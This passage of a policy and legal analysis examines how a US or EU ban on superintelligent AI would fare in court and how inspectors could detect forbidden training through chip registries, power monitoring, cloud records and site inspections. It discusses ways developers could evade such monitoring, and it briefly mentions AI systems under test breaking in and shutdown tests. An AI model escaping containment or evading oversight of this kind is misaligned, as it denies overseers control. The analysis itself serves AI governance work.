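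A developer could also argue that a ban on training restricts speech by preventing the development of systems that produce it. The Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on ink and paper in 1983 because it singled out newspapers. But three years later, in *Arcara v. Cloud Books*, the Court let New York close a bookshop that customers used for prostitution, since the law had nothing to do with books. A ban on training looks more like the bookshop case, provided that Congress's purpose is to prevent mass death and loss of control over AI, not to regulate what chatbots tell people.

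### The TikTok precedent

The most useful recent decision is the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. In 2024 Congress made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of the American operation. TikTok and some of its users sued. The Court unanimously upheld the law as it applied to them on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect.

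The justices assumed without deciding that the law regulated speech, then found it content-neutral. It applied to TikTok because of who controlled the app, and the government's main reason for it was to stop China from collecting data on 170 million Americans, which had nothing to do with what those people posted. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. TikTok objected that China was unlikely to demand the data, but the Court gave "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress". TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing. The Court replied that under intermediate scrutiny the government does not have to choose the mildest measure that would work.

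Defenders of an AI ban need this deference most, because no model has yet killed thousands of people and Congress would have to act on a forecast. The rest of the decision helps them less, because the Court stressed that its holding was narrow and rested on a foreign adversary's control of a huge platform. The Court called the law a "conditional ban" because TikTok could continue under a new owner, whereas the ban in S. 5493 is permanent and gives developers no similar option. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not all the reasoning, gave weight to the years that officials had spent negotiating with TikTok before they turned to a ban. Congress would have a weaker case if it banned superintelligence after only one or two hearings, so the hearings that Sanders can now hold may matter in court as well as in politics.

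Different parts of S. 5493 would probably face different tests. The pause is content-neutral because it applies to any system trained with 10^25 operations, regardless of its output. The precursor clause on weapons is more open to challenge. The Court found the TikTok law content-neutral partly because the company could not avoid it by changing its speech. A developer could perhaps avoid the weapons clause by removing virology from its model, which suggests that the clause depends on subject matter.

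The government would reply that the clause restricts practical help with killing people and does not restrict opinions about viruses. It could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even under a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny. The weapons clause could therefore survive, but the government would need better evidence than it would to defend the pause. Drafters face a tradeoff because training compute, the measure easiest to defend as neutral, is also the one least closely related to danger.

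If a court applied strict scrutiny to the permanent ban, preventing human extinction would clearly count as a compelling interest. The dispute would be over whether a narrower ban would work, such as one that allows research at a few secure sites. Including that exception would make the ban easier to defend.

### Orders that stop a release in advance

An order that stops speech before it happens is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. The judge reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would curtail the magazine's rights, while wrongly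 allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

Supporters of an AI ban make a similar argument about unequal errors. But *Progressive* is weak authority. The government dropped the case within months, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the judge's order. Experts also still dispute what a superintelligent system would do, whereas everyone agreed that hydrogen bombs work.

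A House bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, shows how to write such a power more carefully. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after a written finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. Violating it could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

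These limits resemble those the Supreme Court imposed on film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor must carry the burden of proof, act quickly and take the dispute to a judge. The bill doesn't meet the last requirement, because the developer would have to request the hearing and file the lawsuit. It may not have to, because the Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a content-neutral permit scheme doesn't need the *Freedman* procedures. But even a neutral scheme is vulnerable if officials can leave an application unanswered for years, so the approvals in S. 5493 should have a deadline.

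The bill would also make this power the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders under older laws, but it would leave officials with no alternative if a court struck the power down.

### When the president does not enforce the law

The TikTok law survived in court and then went largely unenforced for a year. President Biden had one day left in office when it took effect, and he had said he would not enforce the deadline (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok went offline and returned almost at once (Wiggin and Dana, 2025, *Supreme Court Update*). On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he issued four more such orders that year. The statute let a president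 extend the deadline only once, by at most 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was making progress. ByteDance handed control to an American-led joint venture in January 2026, keeping a stake of just under 20%.

Nobody could easily make Trump enforce the TikTok ban. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing (a sufficient legal stake) to demand more immigration arrests. A competitor of TikTok might have had a better claim to standing, but it would still have faced the presumption in *Heckler*.

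The penalties did have some effect by themselves. The law allows fines of up to $5,000 for each American user, so the companies that distribute TikTok faced a theoretical maximum of

$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion.

Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for more than three weeks after Trump's first order not to enforce the ban. They restored it only after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. A large company may therefore obey a ban that the president has promised not to enforce, at least until it gets such an assurance.

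An AI ban would be at greater risk of non-enforcement, because a president who thought the country was in a race with China could choose not to enforce it. The best protection is probably to let people outside the federal executive branch enforce it too. The FRONTIER Act would allow state attorneys general to sue over its audit and reporting duties, though its emergency orders would depend on the commerce secretary. A drafter could let state attorneys general enforce the ban itself and let competitors sue, since a company that obeys the law loses business to one that doesn't.

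### Fair notice

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to define what it forbids clearly enough for ordinary people to understand and precisely enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement by police, prosecutors and juries. The Supreme Court applies this test more loosely to business regulation than to crimes, because companies can take legal advice or ask the regulator what a rule means. S. 5493 carries prison terms of up to 20 years, so a court would apply the stricter version.

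*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the best precedent for a developer arguing that a ban is too vague. A federal statute imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing each crime, then decide whether that imagined crime was risky enough. The Supreme Court held that the uncertainty in both steps, taken together, made the clause unconstitutionally vague.

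The ban on a system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains similarly leaves open which human benchmark to use and how to count domains. Either choice could change whether the ban covers the best current models. Developers cannot find the answer in past cases, because there are none.

The government's best argument is that *Johnson* concerned an imaginary crime, while this definition applies to an actual system that experts can examine. In the same opinion, the Court said it did not doubt the validity of laws that require juries to judge the risk of a defendant's actual conduct. A requirement of guilty knowledge also helps. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Court rejected a vagueness challenge to a law on drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones, partly because prosecutors had to prove what the defendant knew. S. 5493 requires only recklessness, which helps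 less. A company whose system outperformed every human expert at nearly everything could not challenge the law for being unclear about weaker systems.

On balance, the ability test is vulnerable to legal challenge if it is used to define a crime, but it is probably adequate as grounds for an order to stop. The precursor clause on deceiving humans is at least as vulnerable as the ability test.

A regulator's rules could fix most of this vagueness. They could list 40 domains, name a test for each, and define human performance as the median score of people who work in that field. A system would be illegal if it beat the median in 21 or more domains. People would argue about the list, but a developer could run the tests and know whether its system was legal. The department could also offer binding advance rulings, as tax authorities do.

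However, if the ban took effect on enactment and the department needed two years to write the rules setting out the tests, nobody would have fair notice of the ability test in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by applying the criminal penalties only from the date of the rules and relying on the compute-based pause until then.

### Letting an agency decide

A ban that leaves more decisions to a regulator is easier for a developer to challenge on the ground that Congress has given away its power to legislate. Congress need only supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, however, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme by six votes to three, though the dissenters wanted a stricter rule.

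*Touby v. United States* (1991), a case about drugs, is closer to an AI ban. Chemists can get around a drug ban by slightly altering the drug, so Congress allowed the attorney general to ban new drugs temporarily to prevent "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Court unanimously upheld that power, even though people could go to prison for breaking the bans.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a delegation that would very likely survive a constitutional challenge. A Commerce Department official could change the compute threshold to account for better algorithms and chips, so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. But the official could only raise the threshold, and gains in training efficiency will sometimes require lowering it.

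A ban imposed by a president acting alone would be much easier to challenge in court than one imposed by an agency with a clear statute. In 2020 Trump tried to ban TikTok under a law on economic emergencies, and federal courts blocked him because the law did not give him that power. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the same law did not authorise his tariffs. A future president who declared AI an emergency, as Sanders wants, could expect a similar challenge to any ban based on that declaration.

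Courts also defer much less to an agency's reading of the law than to its scientific judgments. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, so the department's view of "human" would carry little weight unless Congress expressly let it define the term. By contrast, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that courts should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

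That deference does not apply in a criminal trial, where the jury must find every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. If the offence is building a superintelligent system, the jury, not the department, would decide whether the system was superintelligent, and each side would hire experts. Drug law avoids this problem because the prosecution must prove that the powder was heroin but not that heroin is dangerous. An AI statute could make it a crime to continue after the department had listed a system or ordered the developer to stop. The jury would then need to decide only whether the defendant knew of the listing or order and continued anyway.

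### Compensation for a destroyed model

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A developer ordered to delete a model that cost $500 million would seek compensation.

Strong precedents favor the government against claims for compensation. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer received no compensation when the state banned alcohol and made his brewery nearly worthless. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court did not require Virginia to pay for the value of healthy-looking cedar trees it had cut down because they carried a disease of apple trees. In 1992, the Court said that owners of personal property, as opposed to land, should expect that new rules might make it worthless.

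The developer's best precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court required compensation when the government took part of a farmer's raisin crop. The developer would probably win if officials seized the weights for their own use, but would probably lose if they destroyed the weights because the model was dangerous. The claim is strongest for a model that was legal when it was trained, and very weak for one trained after the ban.

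Congress could pay companies for their banned models anyway. Britain compensated owners when it banned most handguns in 1997, and even a $500 million payment would be small compared with the harms that supporters of a ban fear. The offer would also give a company a reason to hand over its model instead of hiding a copy. The offer should exclude models trained after the ban, because otherwise a developer could build one to sell to the government.

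### State bans and federal preemption

If Congress does nothing, a state could try to pass its own ban. The Constitution limits state laws that burden trade with other states. In the leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although almost all of those pigs lived in other states. By the same reasoning, California could forbid the sale to Californians of models trained above a compute limit, wherever the training took place. It could not punish a company for training a model in Texas if the company never offered that model in California. The justices disagreed about how to weigh a law's local benefits against its burden on national trade, so a developer could still argue that the burden of an AI ban was excessive.

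A valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have been trying to limit state AI laws in several ways.

| Federal measure | State ban on training | State ban on release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Remains valid, but the Justice Department may sue | Same | In force since December 2025 |
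| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Depends on a conflict with federal rules | Same | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Blocked for three years | Apparently allowed | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that the order alone preempts nothing, since the Constitution gives federal statutes and treaties priority over state law but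 does not mention presidential orders. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

No court had done so by the end of November, but pressure has already weakened or stopped state AI legislation. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any judge ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a bill on safety plans and incident reports died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

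Congress clearly can preempt state bans, but it has struggled to agree on how. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower version, the House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still enforce general laws, as well as rules on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model.

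Under that wording, a state could not have enforced SB 1047's conditions on starting a training run. It could probably have enforced the bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, since release is deployment. A developer would argue that a release ban is really a rule about how to build the model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and 203 state lawmakers predicted that technology companies would use such a clause to challenge state laws in court. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but judges it harmful overall because of its preemption clause.

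The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft and is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. A state ban falls outside these areas, so the clause probably wouldn't preempt it. A developer could still claim that a state ban conflicts with federal law, for example if the commerce secretary had examined a model and lifted an emergency order against it while the state continued to forbid the model.

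Even this narrower clause may not last. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The full text is not out, and the existing bill will expire with this Congress in January.

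Technology companies want one national standard because differing state rules are expensive to follow. That argument is strong for reporting forms and audits but weaker for a ban, since a company can comply with the strictest state by not releasing the model at all. A better reason to leave bans to Congress is that a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposes broad preemption but would still have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

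### The European Union

A developer challenging an EU ban would argue mainly about the Union's powers and proportionality. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and the AI Act rests mostly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing to improve trade between member states. But in 2004 the court upheld a ban on selling snus, an oral tobacco, because member states had begun to regulate it differently. The court would probably uphold an EU ban on selling superintelligence for the same reason, especially if some member states had already passed their own bans. A ban on building a system that never leaves the laboratory would be harder to justify as a market rule.

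Proportionality requires a measure to be suitable for its aim, to go no further than necessary, and to impose burdens that are not excessive compared with its benefits. EU judges usually overturn a legislative choice of this kind only if it is manifestly inappropriate. They also accept precautionary measures. In 2002 the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that it endangered people. However, the court required as thorough a scientific assessment as possible and said that a purely hypothetical risk was not enough. A developer would argue that the risk from superintelligence is purely hypothetical. To respond, the Commission would need both expert opinion and experiments on existing models, such as the shutdown tests.

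The developer could also invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects expression, scientific research, business and property. All four rights allow proportionate limits, so a court would again ask whether the ban is proportionate.

An EU ban would have a large gap for military and security systems, which an American ban could cover. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, which is why the AI Act exempts these systems. An EU regulation could therefore stop a company in Paris from selling a superintelligent system, but it probably could not stop the French army from building one.

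## Detecting forbidden training

A ban on training does the most good if inspectors find a forbidden training run before it finishes, because a finished model is a file that people can copy. During the run, the developer needs many chips, buildings and electricity for them, and staff. These all leave traces, but few of the traces prove on their own that someone is training a forbidden model.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check that a company's declared computing matches its description and that nobody is running a large undeclared cluster (a group of connected chips) elsewhere. The paper's methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they may miss smaller forbidden runs.

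### How many chips a run needs

The chip in the earlier examples performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations, where the pause in S. 5493 begins, takes

10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 chip-days.

The table shows how long that takes on clusters of different sizes. The last two columns show how long reaching the same capability would take three years from now, first if the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year, and then if chips also double in speed.

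| Chips | Today | In three years, better algorithms | In three years, faster chips as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 1 day | 13 hours |
| 1,000 | 290 days | 11 days | 5 days |
| 100 | 8 years | 107 days | 54 days |
| 16 | 50 years | 22 months | 11 months |

If no developer would wait more than a year for a run to finish, the smallest cluster worth registering today has about 290,000 / 365 ≈ 800 chips. In three years it would have about 30, or 15 with the faster chips. A register of everyone who owns 800 advanced chips would be fairly short, but 15 chips fit in two servers, and many universities and small companies will own that many. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose sets the threshold at 16 chips. That looks absurdly strict today, when 16 chips would take 50 years to finish the run, but not in three years, when 16 of the faster chips would take 11 months.

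American legislators have considered a far higher threshold. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that expired within weeks, would have made owners report the location of any data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a theoretical maximum of about 10^15, has a tenth of that capacity. Even though chips reach only part of their maximum in practice, such a cluster can finish a 10^25-operation training run in a month, and its owner would not have had to report it. The bill regulated only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the same cluster could train one of those in 290 days. The bill also counted only machines at the same location, so a company could have had several clusters below the threshold without reporting any of them. A better rule would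 make owners report their total holdings.

### What inspectors can observe

Chip sales are the best place to start, because so few companies make advanced chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 million to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024. An order for 10,000 would have been less than 1% of that, but it would still have left plenty of paperwork. Sales records prove that a buyer could train a big model but not whether it did, since companies buy the same chips to run finished models. The records also go out of date if the buyer resells the chips.

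Large data centres are also hard to hide. With cooling and networking, 10,000 chips draw about 14 megawatts, so the owner needs a substantial grid connection, which the utility has to approve and meter. Satellites can detect the heat from an undeclared site, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor and control chips. Power use and heat reveal a large load but not its purpose, since a weather-forecasting centre produces both too. A site with 1,000 chips is much harder to spot because it draws only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,100 American homes.

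Cloud companies already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Without reading a customer's code, a provider could add up the chip-hours and warn the regulator when the customer reached, for example, half the legal limit. For a limit of 10^25 operations, half is about 3.5 million chip-hours. These records would prove how much computing each customer used, but not that the customer was training a model, and they would leave out companies that own their chips. The regulator would also have to combine records from different providers. The 2024 Senate bill would have required identity checks only for foreign customers, which suits export controls but would miss an American company breaking an American ban.

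Spending is a weaker sign. A small company's auditors would probably notice the $14 million needed to rent chips for the run, but a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in that much in two hours. Accounts are more useful for testing a company's explanation of how it uses its chips. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

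Frontier projects also involve a lot of people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of n people who know about an illegal run has an independent chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 1%, the chance that at least one person reports the project is about 94% for 287 people but only 18% for 20. The real chance is probably lower, because a company would choose loyal staff for an illegal project. An insider can supply the best evidence, including what the model is for and who approved it. But an absence of reports is weak evidence that no such project exists, and AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

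### Reports, inspections and records

American officials depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. The office of Rep. George Whitesides says that one of the summer's break-ins by AI systems under test took place without any federal agency knowing in advance.

A duty to report large training runs in advance would be fairly simple to administer. Ansari thinks Biden's 2023 order showed this. But neither that order nor the EU's AI Act created an independent technical way to check the figures companies report. The duty is still worth having, because prosecutors can prove that a company filed a false form much more easily than they can prove that its model is superintelligent.

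A reporting rule can help stop forbidden training only if the report is due before the training ends. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, a note by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a pending bill that would create a public registry of frontier models. Developers would have to register a model before introducing it into commerce, by which time the training is over.

Inspectors can check a report on site by counting the chips, comparing serial numbers with sales records and reading the electricity meter. Ansari rates inspections as usable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. They also need to take the owner by surprise. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking exported chips, lists "periodic on-site audits" as one way to comply. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, rightly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security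 Act* that this doesn't require random or short-notice visits, so an owner would have time to prepare.

Congress would also have to account for *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. They can get one without suspecting a particular violation if they show that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. An AI statute could authorize such warrants, and judges could issue them without notifying the owner.

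An inspector who finds 10,000 busy chips still has to learn what they are doing. One method is to make the developer save copies of the partly trained model at regular intervals, with a record of the data it used in between. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats that part of the training on a cluster that both sides trust, and compares the results. If 5% of the intervals in the record are false, and the comparison always exposes a false one, checking 60 of them would find at least one with a probability of

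1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

With partial re-running, an inspector wouldn't have to repeat the whole training run. But the method tests only the records that the developer hands over, so someone would also have to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think partial re-running could help verify how owners use their chips, but they do not consider it ready.

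Cryptographic proofs would let a developer show that it had performed a computation correctly without revealing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a review published in November, reports measured overhead for running models, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, all far smaller than a training run of 10^25 operations. It also lists seven problems researchers must solve before the proofs become practical.

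### Power meters and chip-based checks

In April 2026, Ansari rated the methods on a four-point scale, from usable now to speculative. The table gives the ratings most relevant to a ban on training.

| Method | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | Chips outside the cloud |
| Site inspections | Usable now | Periods between visits |
| Site power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing |
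| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Coordination between providers |
| Registry of chips | Near-term | Secure identification of each chip |
| Software location checks | Near-term | Location only, not use |
| Repeating recorded training | Needs research and development | No protocol that is both secure and efficient |
| Tamper-resistant operation counters | Needs research and development | No working prototype |
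| Joint cryptographic approval of each run | Speculative | No prototype; unclear who would hold the keys |

Tests since then have made power monitoring look more promising. During training, the chips repeat a cycle of about a second in which they calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Running a finished model for many users (inference) produces a much less regular pattern.

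Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded it training and running 17 open-weight models and doing 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. The measurements came from one chip and fairly small models, and an inspector would need physical access to the machine. A later paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), also relies on measurements from an H200.

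A single meter for a whole site would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one and detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them. The detector gave a false alarm in 1% of five-minute recordings. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would set off the alarm about three times a day.

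Combining a whole day's recordings worked much better. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector still caught at least 87% of runs under the most successful evasion attempt in the study. All these results come from simulated data, however, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector. An alarm would justify an inspection but would be poor evidence in a criminal trial.

Built-in checks on where a chip is are more developed than checks on what it is used for. To check location, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia's location tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and the company will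 require some overseas cloud providers to use it.

The chip industry's trade association had called the Chip Security Act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which had not passed by 4 December.

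The Act would do little to enforce a domestic ban, because it covers exported chips and would not help inspectors find illegal training runs within the country. It also provides no way to switch a chip off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require operators of advanced chips to hold a licence and each chip to verify that licence before going online. If these requirements applied inside the United States, inspectors could use the licensing records as the register they currently lack.

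Secure counters that record how many operations a chip has performed would be more useful still. Nvidia designed the counters in its H100 for debugging, and they would be easy to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, after five and a half years about 24 chips will do what takes 10,000 today, and most of the chips sold by then will have no secure counter.

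### Training across many sites

Developers can train a model in more than one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training "distributed" when a large company combines several of its own data centres, and "decentralised" when many participants contribute chips over the internet.

Google and OpenAI have already trained frontier models across several data centres. Splitting a run this way makes each site's power use a less reliable guide to the run's size, but the sites are still large and a single company is responsible for each run. Decentralised training is a more serious problem for inspectors, because no site has to be large and there may be nobody who can order the whole run to stop.

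Decentralised projects remain much smaller than frontier ones. Ansari gives 10 billion parameters as the largest scale that start-ups had reached, but that figure is out of date. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations,

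which is about a twentieth of 10^25. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a decentralised run of that size could match today's 10^25 models in about three years.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that compulsory registration of clusters makes evasion much harder and easier to detect. But registration needs a minimum size, and Scher and Thiergart point out that it is hard to say which data centres are too small to matter when their owners can combine them. Whistleblowers can report a training run however many sites it uses, so they become more valuable as the sites get smaller.

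### "The Closing Window"

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that trends like these could leave governments unable to restrain AI development by the time they want to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit behind the treaty with the 16-chip line, and takes his plan for restraint from that treaty.

Under the plan, governments would prohibit training above a compute threshold, but people could keep using existing models. Governments would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, such as work on better algorithms or distributed training. Each country would apply these rules at home and let others verify its compliance.

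Barnett focuses on training because restricting it is much easier than restricting use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters, and its developer might be unable to prove that it had deleted every copy.

The paper describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint and classifies each by how easily they could reverse it.

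| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer thinking at the time of use; developing a dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can operate autonomously |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; distributed training; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
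| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

Barnett argues that the window is closing, mainly because chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales, researchers keep publishing better methods for distributed training, companies are racing to automate AI research, and models are becoming more capable. He acknowledges that most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres and that very few factories make advanced chips, so tracking is easier now than it may be later.

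Barnett answers that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share, and the arithmetic supports him. If a country had two million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the missing 20,000 could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about two weeks.

The paper is much less convincing about how much time is left. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, compute needs would fall 27-fold over three years, and a capability that takes 290,000 chip-days today would still take more than 10,000. At the higher rate, they would fall 216,000-fold. One chip could then reach the same capability in less than a day and a half, and no system of registration would work. The sixtyfold estimate comes from a blog post by one of Barnett's colleagues, who writes in the title only that progress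 "might" be that fast.

Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and he concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning would apply in any year, so a legislature can't use it to decide how much to spend now. It is most persuasive for cheap measures, such as a chip register, protection for whistleblowers and research on monitoring, which Barnett says has to advance beyond prototypes. He calls the cost of his recommendations relatively small but doesn't estimate it. One of them, limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, would make universities and start-ups depend on the big cloud companies.

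The plan also assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. Yet Barnett's definition includes any model that could substantially help to develop a dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. METR estimates that Anthropic's research is advancing at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI, so some existing models may be close to meeting this definition. If one meets it, governments would have to monitor how models are used as well as how they are trained, which Barnett says may be prohibitively difficult.

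Restrictions on research may be the legally weakest part of the plan. Barnett thinks governments would need them to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he leaves their exact scope to others. An American court might accept a limit on training compute as a content-neutral rule, but a law that stopped scientists from publishing a more efficient algorithm would restrict speech because of its content, and the government would probably have to defend it under strict scrutiny.

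## Enforcing a ban once copies of the model exist

If inspectors miss an illegal training run, or a legislature bans a model that was legal when its developer trained it, the authorities have to stop people from using a file that already exists. That is harder than enforcing a ban on a physical object. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns. Deleting a copy of a model achieves much less, because anyone with another copy can duplicate it at almost no cost.

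### Copying a model and running it

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a line that carries 10^9 bits a second, which many households can buy, copying it takes

8 × 10^12 / 10^9 = 8,000 seconds,

or about two hours and 13 minutes. Barnett gives roughly that size for the best open-weight models.

Suppose 10,000 people download such a model, the government bans it, and each of them has a 99.9% chance of deleting their copy. About ten copies would survive, and the chance of at least one surviving would be

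1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

Police who recovered 99.9% of a country's banned guns would have done extremely well, but if they recovered all but ten copies of a banned model, the people who kept those ten could make new copies for everyone else within days.

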